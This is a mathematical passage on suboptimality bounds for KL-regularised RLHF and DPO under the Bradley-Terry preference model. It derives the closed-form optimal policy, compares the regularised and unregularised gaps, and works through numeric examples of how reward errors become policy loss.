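# Suboptimality bounds for KL-regularised RLHF under Bradley-Terry preferences

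## Preference data, rewards and the KL-regularised objective

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements about which of two answers is better. It usually comes late in training, after the model has learned to predict text and to imitate good demonstrations. RLHF moves the model towards answers people prefer, while a penalty keeps it near the model it started from. OpenAI's InstructGPT is a well-known early example. One reason for relying on comparisons is that people often find it much easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*).

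A suboptimality bound is a proven limit on how far the trained model can fall short of the best one. A developer can count or set some of the quantities in the bound, such as the number of comparisons and the strength of the KL penalty, but nobody can directly measure others, such as the error in the learned reward.

### Comparisons as data

The theory treats a language model as a policy π that gives each possible response y to a prompt x a probability π(y|x). Running the model means drawing one response from that distribution. Real models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, but most of this theory treats the whole response as a single action, as Xiong, Dong and colleagues did in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). Prompts arrive independently, and no response affects a later prompt. Reinforcement learning researchers call this one-step problem a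 contextual bandit.

Each response y to a prompt x has a true reward r*(x,y), which measures how good the response is. Nobody observes this reward. Annotators see two responses and pick one. In an example that Liu and colleagues take from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on several language models, the prompt asks who the South African president is. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update, and suggested checking a recent source. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

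Each comparison is recorded as (x, y, y', z), where x is the prompt, y and y' are the two responses, and the label z is 1 if the annotator preferred y and 0 if the annotator preferred y'. Many papers put the winner first and drop the label, writing (x, y_w, y_l). Neither format records how much better the winner was.

In the basic setting, a single model, the reference policy π_ref, generates both responses independently and later serves as the reference in the KL penalty. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models*, point out that practice often differs from this, since the responses may come from another model or a mixture of models, as in the PRISM example. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, trained a dialogue model on 170,000 conversations released by Anthropic without knowing which model had written the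 responses, so they had to approximate π_ref by fine-tuning an off-the-shelf model on the preferred answers.

### The Bradley-Terry model

Getting from wins and losses to a reward takes an assumption about how people choose. Almost all of this literature uses the one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed in 1952 for paired comparisons. An annotator prefers y to y' with probability

σ(r*(x,y) − r*(x,y')), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

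The logistic function σ converts the difference in reward between two responses into the probability that the higher-reward one is preferred. Equal rewards give an even split, a difference of 1 gives a 73% preference, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 5 gives 99.3%. The difference in reward equals the logarithm of the odds of being preferred, so rescaling the rewards changes the preferences. Doubling every reward, for example, would turn a 73% preference into an 88% one. Several papers assume rewards between 0 and 1, which under this model means that no response is preferred to another more than 73% of the time.

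*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) places the Bradley-Terry model in a wider family, in which an annotator perceives each response's true reward plus random noise and picks the response with the higher perceived reward. If the noise follows a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), the win probability is σ of the reward difference, while other kinds of noise give other curves. The Bradley-Terry assumption excludes cycles, in which most people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and Xu and colleagues think that human preferences probably violate it. In its basic form, the model also assumes that all annotators share the same r*.

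Only the difference between two rewards enters the formula, and both belong to the same prompt. Take any reward r and add to it a quantity f(x) that depends on the prompt alone. For every pair of responses,

(r(x,y) + f(x)) − (r(x,y') + f(x)) = r(x,y) − r(x,y'),

so every preference probability stays as it was. Rewards of 3 and 2 fit the data exactly as well as rewards of 103 and 102. No number of comparisons can therefore reveal the level of the reward on a prompt, or whether the best answer to one prompt is better than the best answer to another. Only differences between responses to the same prompt are learnable.

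When two policies answer the same prompts, f(x) adds the same amount to the expected reward of both, so it doesn't affect the comparison between them. But the reward error Δ = r̂ − r*, the difference between the fitted reward r̂ and the true reward r*, is not well defined until we fix the reward's level for each prompt. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) requires the reward to average zero over the reference policy's responses to each prompt, and shows that this can be done without loss of generality.

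### The objective and its solution

Without a KL penalty, the best policy would always give the response with the highest reward. Developers avoid this target because a fitted reward is accurate only for responses like those in its training data, and a model optimised far beyond that data ends up exploiting the reward's errors. Even a good reward can give poor results when maximised outright. For example, Xiong and colleagues mention that a policy maximising a safety reward tends to avoid answering at all.

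The usual remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from π_ref. The charge is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which for a given prompt is

KL(π‖π_ref) = Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ).

It is zero if the two policies agree and positive otherwise. If π_ref splits evenly between two responses and π splits 90 to 10, the divergence is 0.37. If π gives any probability at all to a response that π_ref never produces, the divergence is infinite. The KL-regularised objective is the expected reward minus β times this quantity:

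J_β(π) = E[r*(x,y)] − β · E[KL(π‖π_ref)],

where both expectations average over prompts and y comes from π. A large β holds the policy close to the reference, and a small one lets it pursue reward.

This report writes β for the weight on the KL penalty. Symbols for it vary between papers, so formulas are easy to misread when compared. Xiong and colleagues write η for this weight, and Liu and colleagues write τ. Kang uses η for 1/β, so a bound that grows with η in that paper gets worse as the penalty weakens.

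This objective has an exact solution, and Rafailov and colleagues give the derivation in a few lines. Fix a prompt and move the reward inside the logarithm:

Σ_y π(y|x) [ r(x,y) − β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) ] = −β Σ_y π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) ).

The right-hand side would be a KL divergence if the inner denominator were a probability distribution. It is not one yet, because it need not sum to one. So let Z(x) = Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) be its sum, and let π_r be the distribution that results from dividing by Z(x). The objective for this prompt then equals

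β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π_r).

The policy appears only in the second term. A KL divergence is never negative and reaches zero only when the two distributions coincide, so the best choice is π = π_r. For the true reward, this gives the regularised optimum:

π*_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r*(x,y)/β) / Z(x).

The optimal policy is the reference policy with each response's probability multiplied by the exponential of its reward divided by β, then rescaled. If two responses are equally likely under π_ref and differ in reward by 1, the optimal policy gives the better one 73% of the probability at β = 1 and 88% at β = 0.5. At β = 0.1, the default in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, the odds are about 22,000 to one, although annotators would still pick the worse response about a quarter of the time. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* points out that an error that looks minor in the reward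 can become a large one in the policy.

Two more properties follow from the formula. First, adding f(x) to the reward multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor, so the optimal policy does not change. Finding this policy therefore does not require knowing f(x), which comparisons cannot reveal. Second, a response that π_ref never gives keeps probability zero, however good it might be. Kang shows that if rewards lie between −B and B, optimisation changes the probability of any response by a factor of at most exp(2B/β) in either direction. With B = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is nearly 500 million, so the bound constrains the policy very little.

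### Two gaps

Let π̂ be the policy that a method produces. Papers use the word "suboptimality" for two common ways of scoring π̂.

The unregularised gap is the highest expected true reward any policy could get, minus the expected true reward of π̂. The regularised gap is J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π̂), which penalises both policies for their KL divergence from π_ref. By the derivation above, it equals β · E[KL(π̂‖π*_β)], so it measures how far π̂ is from the regularised optimum π*_β.

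These can differ greatly, for example when there is one prompt with two responses, whose rewards are 1 and 0, π_ref gives each response probability 1/2, and β = 1.

| Policy | Chance of the better response | Unregularised gap | Regularised gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularised optimum π*_β | 73% | 0.27 | 0 |
| Always the better response | 100% | 0 | 0.31 |
| Reference policy π_ref | 50% | 0.50 | 0.12 |

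The two measures have different optimal policies, and each policy is suboptimal under the other measure. Even the untrained model has a smaller regularised gap than a policy that always gives the better response. At β = 0.1, the conflict between the top two rows almost disappears because the regularised optimum picks the better response nearly every time.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, define both gaps side by side and bound the difference between them. If π_best is a policy with the highest expected reward, then

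unregularised gap ≤ regularised gap + β · E[KL(π_best‖π_ref)] − β · E[KL(π̂‖π_ref)].

The middle term comes from the KL penalty. It can be reduced only by lowering β, not by collecting more data. Even if a theorem shows that the regularised gap goes to zero at a fixed β, a constant loss of true reward can therefore remain.

Theorems differ in which gap they bound. Xu and colleagues, whose doubly robust method adds an importance-weighted correction to a preference model, bound the unregularised gap, as do Nika and colleagues in their main comparison. Xiong and colleagues bound the regularised gap, as does *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026). *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) combines the two, comparing π̂ with the regularised optimum but measuring only unregularised performance, on the ground that this is often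 what matters in practice. This hybrid gap can be negative. In the table, the policy that always gives the better response beats π*_β by 0.27 on this measure. The same paper notes that a policy very close to π*_β can still have an infinite regularised gap if it puts even a tiny probability on a response that π_ref never gives. Most analyses rule this out by assuming that the probability ratios are bounded.

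An upper bound guarantees that a method's gap is no larger than some expression, while a lower bound shows that no method can keep its gap below some expression on every problem. With n comparisons, a gap of O(1/n) is at most a constant times 1/n for large n, though the constant may be very large. Shrinking the gap tenfold takes a hundred times as much data at the slow rate, O(1/√n), and ten times as much at the fast rate, O(1/n).

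In *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF*, Zhao, Ye and colleagues (2024) proved upper and lower bounds for the regularised gap. The number of samples sufficient to bring the gap below a small ε is of order 1/ε, called the fast rate, and no method can achieve a smaller order. Earlier analyses gave a bound of order 1/ε², the same as without the KL penalty.

The choice of gap can change the rate even when the fitted reward is the same. Kang compares the regularised gap, which falls like 1/n, with the true reward lost by always giving the response that r̂ ranks highest. This loss falls exponentially in n, provided that on every prompt the best response beats all others by some fixed margin. It falls faster because r̂ only has to rank the best response first, whereas matching π*_β requires accurate probabilities for every response.

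### Two routes from comparisons to a policy

PPO-style methods fit a reward and then optimise it with proximal policy optimisation, a reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy in small steps. The fitting step uses maximum likelihood to choose, from some class of rewards, the r̂ that makes the recorded choices most probable. This means minimising the average of −log σ(r̂(x,y_w) − r̂(x,y_l)). A pair's loss is 0.31 if r̂ ranks it correctly by a margin of 1, and 1.31 if r̂ ranks it wrongly by the same margin. If the reward is a weighted sum of fixed features, this is ordinary logistic regression on feature differences. In practice the reward model is a language model whose output layer is replaced by one that returns a single number. The optimisation step then maximises the KL-regularised objective with r̂ in place of r*. The exact solution is π̂ ∝ π_ref · exp(r̂/β), but developers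 can't evaluate it directly for a language model because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response. They instead use PPO to improve the policy by trial and error, with the adjusted reward r̂(x,y) − β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)).

DPO-style methods, named after direct preference optimisation, skip the separate reward. Rafailov and colleagues took the closed-form solution and solved it for the reward instead of the policy:

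r(x,y) = β log( π_r(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula like any other f(x). What remains is a preference probability written entirely in terms of policies. DPO chooses the π̂ that minimises the average of

−log σ( β log( π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x) ) − β log( π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x) ) ).

This is the same maximum-likelihood fit as before, with β log(π/π_ref) in place of the reward. Training does not require sampling from the model. Rafailov and colleagues also proved that the substitution loses no generality if π_ref gives every response some probability, because for any reward there is then exactly one shift f(x) that puts it in this form.

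The two routes therefore lead to the same policy whenever every optimisation is exact and the policies available to DPO are exactly those that the reward class induces through the closed form. Any difference in their guarantees must have another source, such as the choice of classes or the failure of an assumption.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) dispute this equivalence in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*. They argue that DPO's derivation requires the regularised optimum to favour the preferred response in every pair, and that it may not do so when π_ref strongly favours the other response. They are right about the optimum. If π_ref gives the better of two responses a 1% chance, the rewards differ by 1 and β = 1, then π*_β gives it only 2.7%. But the reward formula above is an identity that holds for any π_ref, so with enough data DPO has the same 2.7% target. The problem comes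 from the objective, which both methods share. The paper's argument that the methods diverge assumes that the same response always wins a given pair. Under Bradley-Terry the worse response wins 27% of these comparisons, which keeps DPO's log-ratio finite. If each pair has just one label and the policy is flexible enough to fit every label, the log-ratio does grow without limit, but so would a separately fitted reward. The paper's example does show that a policy can have a regularised gap of zero and still nearly always give the worse response.

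### Exact optimisation

Most theorems in this area assume that each optimisation problem is solved exactly. Xiong and colleagues explicitly set computational difficulties aside by introducing a "policy improvement oracle", which takes a reward r and returns the exact policy proportional to π_ref · exp(r/β). Zhao and colleagues do the same. For DPO, the assumption is that training finds the true minimum of the loss. A bound for a "PPO-style" method therefore applies to the exact maximiser of PPO's objective and does not account for errors PPO makes in optimising it.

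PPO is only an approximate optimiser, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) stresses. Besides the KL penalty, it limits how far each update may move from the previous policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) argues that together these constraints confine the policy to the overlap of two regions, one around the reference and one around the latest policy. Building both limits into the objective as KL penalties raised the mean reward on a helpfulness task from 9.07 to 9.52, and the win rate against the starting model from 81% to 88%.

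An experiment by Rafailov and colleagues isolates the effect of imperfect optimisation. They trained GPT-2-large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier as the true reward. One version of PPO optimised that reward directly, so its reward error was zero. An exact optimiser would have returned the regularised optimum, which no other policy can beat at the same KL divergence. Yet DPO, which learned from comparisons, reached a higher reward for a given divergence. PPO's shortfall therefore came from the optimisation, which these bounds do not cover.

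Nika and colleagues are among those who later drop the oracle assumption. They use gradient-based updates instead, for rewards that are linear in fixed features and policies whose log-probabilities are linear up to normalisation. The extra error then shrinks exponentially with the number of update steps, but transformer training is much less well behaved than this setting.

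## How a reward error becomes a policy loss

If the optimiser is exact, the learned policy π̂ can differ from the regularised optimum π*_β only because of the reward error Δ = r̂ − r*. Any bound on the regularised gap therefore needs a step that converts a bound on Δ into a bound on the gap. This step is algebraic and uses no data, but it determines whether halving the reward error halves the gap or quarters it.

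### The regularised gap is a KL divergence

As the derivation of π*_β implies, the regularised gap is a KL divergence:

J_β(π*_β) − J_β(π) = β · E[KL(π‖π*_β)].

This holds for any policy π, including one produced by a flawed optimiser. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (Han, Goyal and Ma, 2026) uses it to analyse DPO, which has no separate reward model. In DPO, β log(π/π_ref) takes the place of the reward, so a DPO policy has a reward error Δ, as a PPO-style policy does.

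Andrew Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, gives the multi-step version of the identity. The loss is β times the discounted sum of the KL divergences at each step along the path the learned policy takes. Liu credits the identity to papers from 2017 and 2020 on regularised reinforcement learning.

The identity also shows that the regularised gap penalises lost variety. Suppose π*_β splits its probability evenly among 1,000 equally good answers, and π always gives the same one. Both policies earn the same true reward, but the regularised gap is β log 1000, or 0.69 at β = 0.1.

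### The exact cost of a reward error

Now let π̂ be the optimal policy under r̂. Both policies have the closed form, π̂ ∝ π_ref exp(r̂/β) and π*_β ∝ π_ref exp(r*/β). Dividing one by the other cancels π_ref, so only the reward error remains:

π*_β(y|x) = π̂(y|x) exp(−Δ(x,y)/β) / E_π̂[exp(−Δ/β)].

The denominator just makes the probabilities sum to one. Put this into KL(π̂‖π*_β), which is the average of log(π̂/π*_β) under π̂, and multiply by β. On each prompt,

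regularised gap = E_π̂[Δ] + β log E_π̂[exp(−Δ/β)].

This expression for the gap on a single prompt is exact for reward errors of any size. The overall gap is the average of the gaps on each prompt, and since none of these is negative, errors on different prompts cannot offset each other.

Adding a constant f(x) to the estimated reward of every response to a prompt x raises the first term by f(x) and lowers the second by the same amount. These changes cancel, so the policy loss is unaffected by such shifts, which cannot be identified from comparisons.

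For small errors, a series expansion of the logarithm gives −E_π̂[Δ] + Var_π̂(Δ)/(2β) for the second term, plus smaller terms. The averages cancel, and

regularised gap ≈ Var_π̂(Δ) / (2β).

The loss is second order in the reward error, so halving the error reduces the loss to about a quarter. This happens because π*_β maximises a smooth objective, the expected reward minus the KL penalty. A small step away from π*_β changes both terms by almost the same amount, so the changes nearly cancel.

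The regularised gap can also be expressed using the function F(r) = β log Σ_y π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), the best regularised value any policy could achieve on the prompt if the reward were r. F is convex, and its gradient at r̂ is the policy π̂. The gap is the height of F above its tangent at r̂, measured at r*. This height, called a Bregman divergence, is second order in the reward error r* − r̂ because F is smooth. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) derives its quadratic bound from this property.

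Large errors behave differently. The quantity exp(−Δ/β) is greatest at the response that r̂ underrates most, so the second term of the exact formula is at most −min Δ. The gap is then at most E_π̂[Δ] − min Δ, which cannot exceed the range of Δ, meaning its largest value minus its smallest. Hoeffding's lemma, a standard inequality for bounded random quantities, adds a quadratic limit. Together they give, on each prompt,

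regularised gap ≤ min{ range, range²/(8β) }.

The quadratic limit is the smaller one when the range is below 8β, and it is sometimes close to the actual gap. For example, using the reference policy without further training is equivalent to fitting a constant reward. If true rewards lie between 0 and 1, Δ then has a range of at most 1 and the gap is at most 1/(8β), or 0.125 at β = 1. The actual gap is 0.120 if the reference policy chooses with equal probability between two responses with rewards 1 and 0. Liu also proves that if the range of Δ is at most β, the gap is at most 0.72 · Var_π̂(Δ)/β. The coefficient 0.72 is not far above the 0.5 that holds in the limit of tiny errors.

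No method can avoid this change from quadratic to linear. Suppose the data don't determine whether the first of two responses is better or worse than the second by d, and π_ref gives each probability 1/2. Liu shows that any policy's regularised gaps in the two cases add up to at least 2β log cosh(d/(2β)). This bound is about d²/(4β) when d is well below β, and close to d when d is much larger than β.

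Liu studies a somewhat different problem from RLHF, in which the learner knows the rewards but has to estimate how actions lead from one state to the next. The error is therefore in the estimated long-run value of each action. The simulations show both regimes, with the worst-case loss falling like 1/√n at first and like 1/n once the error is well below β. On seven test problems with a million samples per state-action pair, the many-step counterpart of Var/(2β) matched the measured loss to within 2.1%.

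### An example with two responses

The earlier example had a prompt with two responses, worth 1 and 0, that were equally likely under the reference policy. At β = 1, π*_β gives the better one 73.1% of the time.

Suppose r̂ is 0.2 too low for the better response, so the estimated rewards are 0.8 and 0. The learned policy gives the better response 69.0% of the time. In the exact formula, E_π̂[Δ] is −0.2 × 0.690 = −0.1380, and the logarithmic term is log(0.690 × e^0.2 + 0.310) = 0.1422. The regularised gap is their sum, about 0.0042. With an error of 0.1, the gap is 0.0010.

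| Better response underrated by | β | Chance of the better response under π̂ | Regularised gap | Var_π̂(Δ)/(2β) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 71.1% | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 69.0% | 0.0042 | 0.0043 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 45.0% | 0.17 | 0.18 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | nearly 100% | 0.00000002 | 0.00000005 |
| 1.2 | 0.05 | 1.8% | 0.98 | 0.25 |

An error of 1.2 reverses the ranking, because the better response now has an estimated reward of −0.2. At β = 1 this is fairly harmless. The policy still splits its answers almost evenly, and the variance formula remains accurate. At β = 0.05 the policy gives the worse response 98% of the time, and its loss is nearly the maximum possible. The variance formula is badly wrong because π̂ rarely produces the response whose reward r̂ misestimates.

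Weakening the penalty increases the loss from reward errors that change the ranking of responses, but it makes most other errors irrelevant, despite the 1/β in the formula. In the fourth row, an error of 0.2 leaves the ranking intact, and at β = 0.05 both policies pick the better response almost every time, so the error causes almost no loss.

Overrating and underrating a response by the same amount can also produce very different regularised gaps, because the formula weights errors by how often π̂ gives each response. Suppose two responses are equally good, π_ref gives one of them 1% of the time, and β = 0.1. If r̂ overrates the rare response by 1, the learned policy gives it 99.6% of the time, and the gap is 0.46. If r̂ underrates it by 1, the policy almost never gives it, and the gap is 0.001. Both errors have the same average size under π_ref, so they would look equally serious if the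 reward model were tested on the reference policy's responses.

### The classical decomposition

Older proofs usually take another route, which Zhao and colleagues set out before giving their own. Let Ĵ be the KL-regularised objective with r̂ in place of r*. Adding and subtracting estimated rewards gives, on each prompt,

regularised gap = E_π*_β[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*] + ( Ĵ(π*_β) − Ĵ(π̂) ).

The bracket cannot be positive, since π̂ maximises Ĵ. Dropping it leaves the classical decomposition:

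regularised gap ≤ E_π*_β[r* − r̂] + E_π̂[r̂ − r*].

The first term in the decomposition is the amount by which r̂ underrates the optimal policy's responses, and the second is the amount by which it overrates the learned policy's responses. The decomposition helps explain pessimism, which optimises a lower confidence estimate of the reward. If r̂ never exceeds r*, the second term cannot be positive, so only errors on the optimal policy's responses can add to the loss.

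The KL identity tells us exactly how much the proof gives away by dropping the bracket. Applied to Ĵ, whose optimum is π̂, it says that the bracket equals −β KL(π*_β‖π̂). The right-hand side of the classical decomposition is therefore

β KL(π̂‖π*_β) + β KL(π*_β‖π̂),

the regularised gap plus the same divergence taken in the other direction. For small errors the two divergences are nearly equal, so the decomposition overstates the gap by a factor of about two. It is still second order. With the error of 0.2 at β = 1, the terms are 0.1462 and −0.1380, which sum to 0.0082, against a true gap of 0.0042.

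The older analyses lose the second order in the next step. They need to relate the two terms to the average error on the training data, so they take absolute values and then move both averages to π_ref:

regularised gap ≤ E_π*_β|Δ| + E_π̂|Δ| ≤ 2C · E_π_ref|Δ| ≤ 2C · √(E_π_ref[Δ²]).

C is the coverage constant, an upper bound on how many times more probable a response is under either policy than under π_ref. In the example, taking absolute values raises 0.0082 to 0.284, because two terms that nearly cancelled now add. Taking the expectation under π_ref instead, with C = 2, gives 0.4, almost a hundred times the true gap, and the final root-mean-square step gives 0.57. Reducing the reward error to 0.1 halves all three bounds (0.284, 0.4 and 0.57), while the true gap falls to a quarter of its value.

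Before we take absolute values, the right-hand side is E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*_β[Δ], the same function averaged under two policies. When Δ is small, the policies are close, so the difference is a small error multiplied by a small change in probabilities, which makes it second order in Δ. Taking absolute values loses both this second-order behaviour and the invariance to prompt-level shifts. If r̂ overrates both responses by a further 10, the policy stays the same, but the sum of the absolute terms rises to about 20.

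### A quadratic bound that data can control

Zhao and colleagues avoid absolute values by moving gradually from the true reward to the estimated one. Let r_t = r* + tΔ, where t runs from 0 to 1, and let π_t be the optimal policy for r_t. This path starts at π*_β and ends at π̂. As t increases, the regularised gap of π_t grows at the rate t · Var_{π_t}(Δ)/β, which is zero at the start. Adding up the growth gives an exact expression on each prompt, which Han and colleagues use in an equivalent form:

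regularised gap = (1/β) ∫₀¹ t · Var_{π_t}(Δ) dt.

If the variance hardly changes along the path, the integral is half of it, and Var/(2β) reappears.

Zhao and colleagues use the mean value theorem instead of integrating. Their lemma states that for some γ between 0 and 1,

regularised gap ≤ (1/β) · E[Δ(x,y)²], with y drawn from π_f and f = γ r̂ + (1 − γ) r*.

The lemma as printed also equates the gap with Var_{π_f}(Δ)/β, averaged over prompts, but this omits a factor of γ that appears in the appendix proof. The upper bound still holds because γ is at most 1.

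Regression and maximum likelihood can control a mean squared error, so the lemma is easy to combine with results on reward fitting. However, its bound is somewhat loose. In the example with an error of 0.2, it gives about 0.028, seven times the true gap. Much of the excess comes from using Δ² in place of the variance, which makes the bound sensitive to prompt-level shifts. Since these shifts do not change the policy, one can first subtract from Δ its average under π_f, which lowers the bound to about 0.008. Zhao and colleagues allow for such a shift in their coverage condition for preference data.

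A harder problem is that the average is over π_f, which depends on the unknown true reward and which nobody has sampled from. Zhao and colleagues therefore collect data in two stages. They use a first batch from π_ref to bring the reward error below β on every response, then draw a second batch from the policy fitted to the first. Every response is then at most e⁴ (about 55) times as likely under π_f as under the policy that generated the second batch.

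*Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) follows the same interpolation argument, then uses a coverage assumption to express the result in terms of π_ref. The privacy constraint on its reward estimate changes the size of the reward error but not how that error becomes a policy loss.

Taking the lemma's average under π_ref instead gives a bound of (C/β) · E_π_ref[Δ²], where C must now cover π_f. With the same C, this bound is tighter than the absolute-value bound when the root-mean-square error under π_ref is less than 2β. For the error of 0.2, this bound is 0.04 and the absolute-value bound is 0.57. When β is very small, the absolute-value bound may be tighter until the reward model becomes accurate enough.

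### From the regularised gap to true reward

The second-order result applies to the regularised gap, while the loss in true reward is first-order in the reward error. With the error of 0.2 at β = 1, the learned policy gives the better response 4.1 percentage points less often than π*_β does, so its true reward is 0.041 lower. It also stays closer to π_ref, which reduces its KL penalty by 0.037. The regularised gap is the difference between these two amounts, about 0.004, which is a tenth of the loss in true reward.

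A reward error can also raise true reward. If r̂ overrates the better response by 1, the learned policy gives it 88% of the time instead of 73%, and true reward rises by 0.15 even though the regularised gap is 0.067. A small regularised gap does limit how much true reward can be lost. For rewards between 0 and 1, the loss relative to π*_β is at most √(regularised gap/(2β)), by Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the distance between two distributions in terms of their KL divergence. For the error of 0.2, this limit is 0.046, close to the actual loss of 0.041.

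The regularised optimum itself also earns less than the best policy, π_best, because the penalty holds it back. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, give two limits on this cost. The first has a short proof. Let R(π) be the expected true reward of π. Then

R(π_best) − β E[KL(π_best‖π_ref)] = J_β(π_best) ≤ J_β(π*_β) ≤ R(π*_β).

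The first inequality holds because π*_β maximises J_β, and the second because a KL divergence is never negative. Rearranging shows that the penalty lowers expected reward by at most β · E[KL(π_best‖π_ref)]. If several responses tie for best, we can choose the π_best closest to π_ref. Its divergence on each prompt is then log(1/p), where p is the total probability that π_ref gives to the best responses.

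In the two-response example with β = 0.2, this bound is 0.2 × log 2 = 0.139. The regularised optimum gives the worse response 0.67% of the time, so the true loss is 0.0067. Most of the excess over the true loss comes from the second inequality, which drops the KL penalty of π*_β. Müller and Cayci also prove a version that subtracts this penalty, which gives 0.0080.

Their other limit explains why the true cost is so small. Suppose the best response leads every other by a margin of at least c. The closed form makes any other response y less likely than the best one by a factor of at least exp(−c/β), apart from the ratio of their probabilities under π_ref. For rewards between 0 and 1, this means that

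penalty's own cost ≤ ((1 − p)/p) · exp(−c/β).

In the example, the right-hand side is e^(−5), or 0.0067. Müller and Cayci prove the corresponding result for decisions over many steps. They also prove a lower bound with the same exponential rate, so the two bounds differ only by factors polynomial in 1/β.

The factor 1/p can be large for language models, because good answers may be rare under π_ref. Suppose the best responses have a total probability of one in a million and lead by a margin of c = 1. At β = 0.1, the regularised optimum produces one of them only 2% of the time and loses 0.98 of the possible reward. Both bounds are above 1 and therefore uninformative. At β = 0.05, it produces one of them 99.8% of the time, so the actual loss is 0.002, while the bound based on KL divergence is still 0.69. The policy switches to the best responses near β = c/log(1/p), about 0.07 here, and the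 loss falls exponentially only when β is below that point.

The unregularised gap of π̂ has three parts:

unregularised gap = regularised gap + penalty's own cost + β · ( E[KL(π*_β‖π_ref)] − E[KL(π̂‖π_ref)] ).

For the error of 0.2 at β = 1, this becomes 0.310 = 0.004 + 0.269 + 0.037. The reward error accounts for only the first and last parts, so most of the loss would remain even with a perfect reward model. The last part is negative when r̂ overestimates the better response's lead. Replacing the loss due to the penalty with its KL limit gives Nika and colleagues' upper bound on the difference between the two gaps, and dropping that loss gives their lower bound.

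Lowering β reduces the true reward lost to the KL penalty but raises the bound on the regularised gap. Let V be the variance of the reward error and K the average of KL(π_best‖π_ref). If we treat V as fixed and use the small-error formula, the total loss of true reward is at most about V/(2β) + βK. This bound is smallest at β = √(V/(2K)), where it equals √(2VK). It is then proportional to √V, the typical size of the error, rather than to V, so the second-order advantage is lost. Liu reaches the same conclusion for many-step problems, where the slow rate returns if the penalty is used only to approximate the unregularised optimum.

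If the best response leads by a margin of at least c on every prompt and p is fixed, β only has to fall to about c/log(1/ε) to reduce the loss from the penalty to order ε. The bound on the regularised gap is then about V · log(1/ε)/(2c), so the loss from the reward error remains second order up to a logarithmic factor.

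## How well comparisons pin down the reward

Bounding the policy loss also requires a bound on the reward error. If the reward class contains r* (realisability), maximum likelihood on n labelled comparisons keeps this error small, but only on average over pairs like those the annotators saw, and only for the difference in reward within a pair. The proof first shows that the fitted reward predicts the annotators' choices well, then converts errors in predicted probabilities into errors in reward differences. This conversion introduces a factor exponential in the range of the rewards.

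### From likelihood to preference probabilities

Zhao and colleagues prove the result for general reward classes, but it is simplest for a class of N rewards. Take any reward r in the class. For the i-th recorded pair, let p_i(z) be the probability that r gives to label z, and let p*_i(z) be the true probability. The square root of the ratio p_i(z)/p*_i(z), averaged over the annotator's random choice, is

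Σ_z p*_i(z) √(p_i(z)/p*_i(z)) = Σ_z √(p_i(z) p*_i(z)) = 1 − H_i²/2,

where H_i² = Σ_z (√p_i(z) − √p*_i(z))² is the squared Hellinger distance between the two distributions. It is zero only if r predicts this pair perfectly.

Multiplying these ratios over all n pairs gives the square root of the likelihood ratio between r and r*. Since the labels are independent, its average is at most exp(−½ Σ H_i²), so a reward that predicts badly will usually have a far lower likelihood than r*. Markov's inequality makes this precise: a non-negative random quantity exceeds N/δ times its average with probability at most δ/N. Adding up these failure probabilities over the N rewards, we have with probability at least 1 − δ, for every r in the class,

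√(likelihood of r / likelihood of r*) ≤ (N/δ) · exp(−½ Σ H_i²).

The fitted reward r̂ maximises the likelihood, so for r̂ the left-hand side is at least 1. Taking logarithms gives Σ H_i² ≤ 2 log(N/δ). The squared error in a preference probability is never more than H_i², and therefore

average squared error in predicted probability ≤ 2 log(N/δ) / n.

With a million candidate rewards, 10,000 comparisons and δ = 0.05, the bound is 0.0034, which corresponds to a typical error of about 6 percentage points. The bound depends on the number of candidates only through its logarithm, so squaring that number roughly doubles the bound.

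For infinite classes, Zhao and colleagues replace N with a covering number, the smallest number of rewards needed for every reward in the class to be within a small distance ε of one of them. Changing a reward by at most ε changes the log-probability of a label by at most 2ε, so this approximation adds little error. For a class with d adjustable weights, the logarithm of the covering number grows roughly like d log(1/ε). Zhao and colleagues also extend the bound from the recorded pairs to new pairs from the same source, which adds a term of order B² log(N/δ)/n to the squared error in reward differences, where B is the range of the rewards.

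### From probabilities to reward differences

At a reward difference of u, the slope of the Bradley-Terry curve is

σ'(u) = σ(u)(1 − σ(u)) = 1/(2 + e^u + e^(−u)).

When the reward difference u is large, the slope of the Bradley-Terry preference curve is close to e^(−u). On this flat part of the curve, a large change in u barely changes how often annotators prefer each response.

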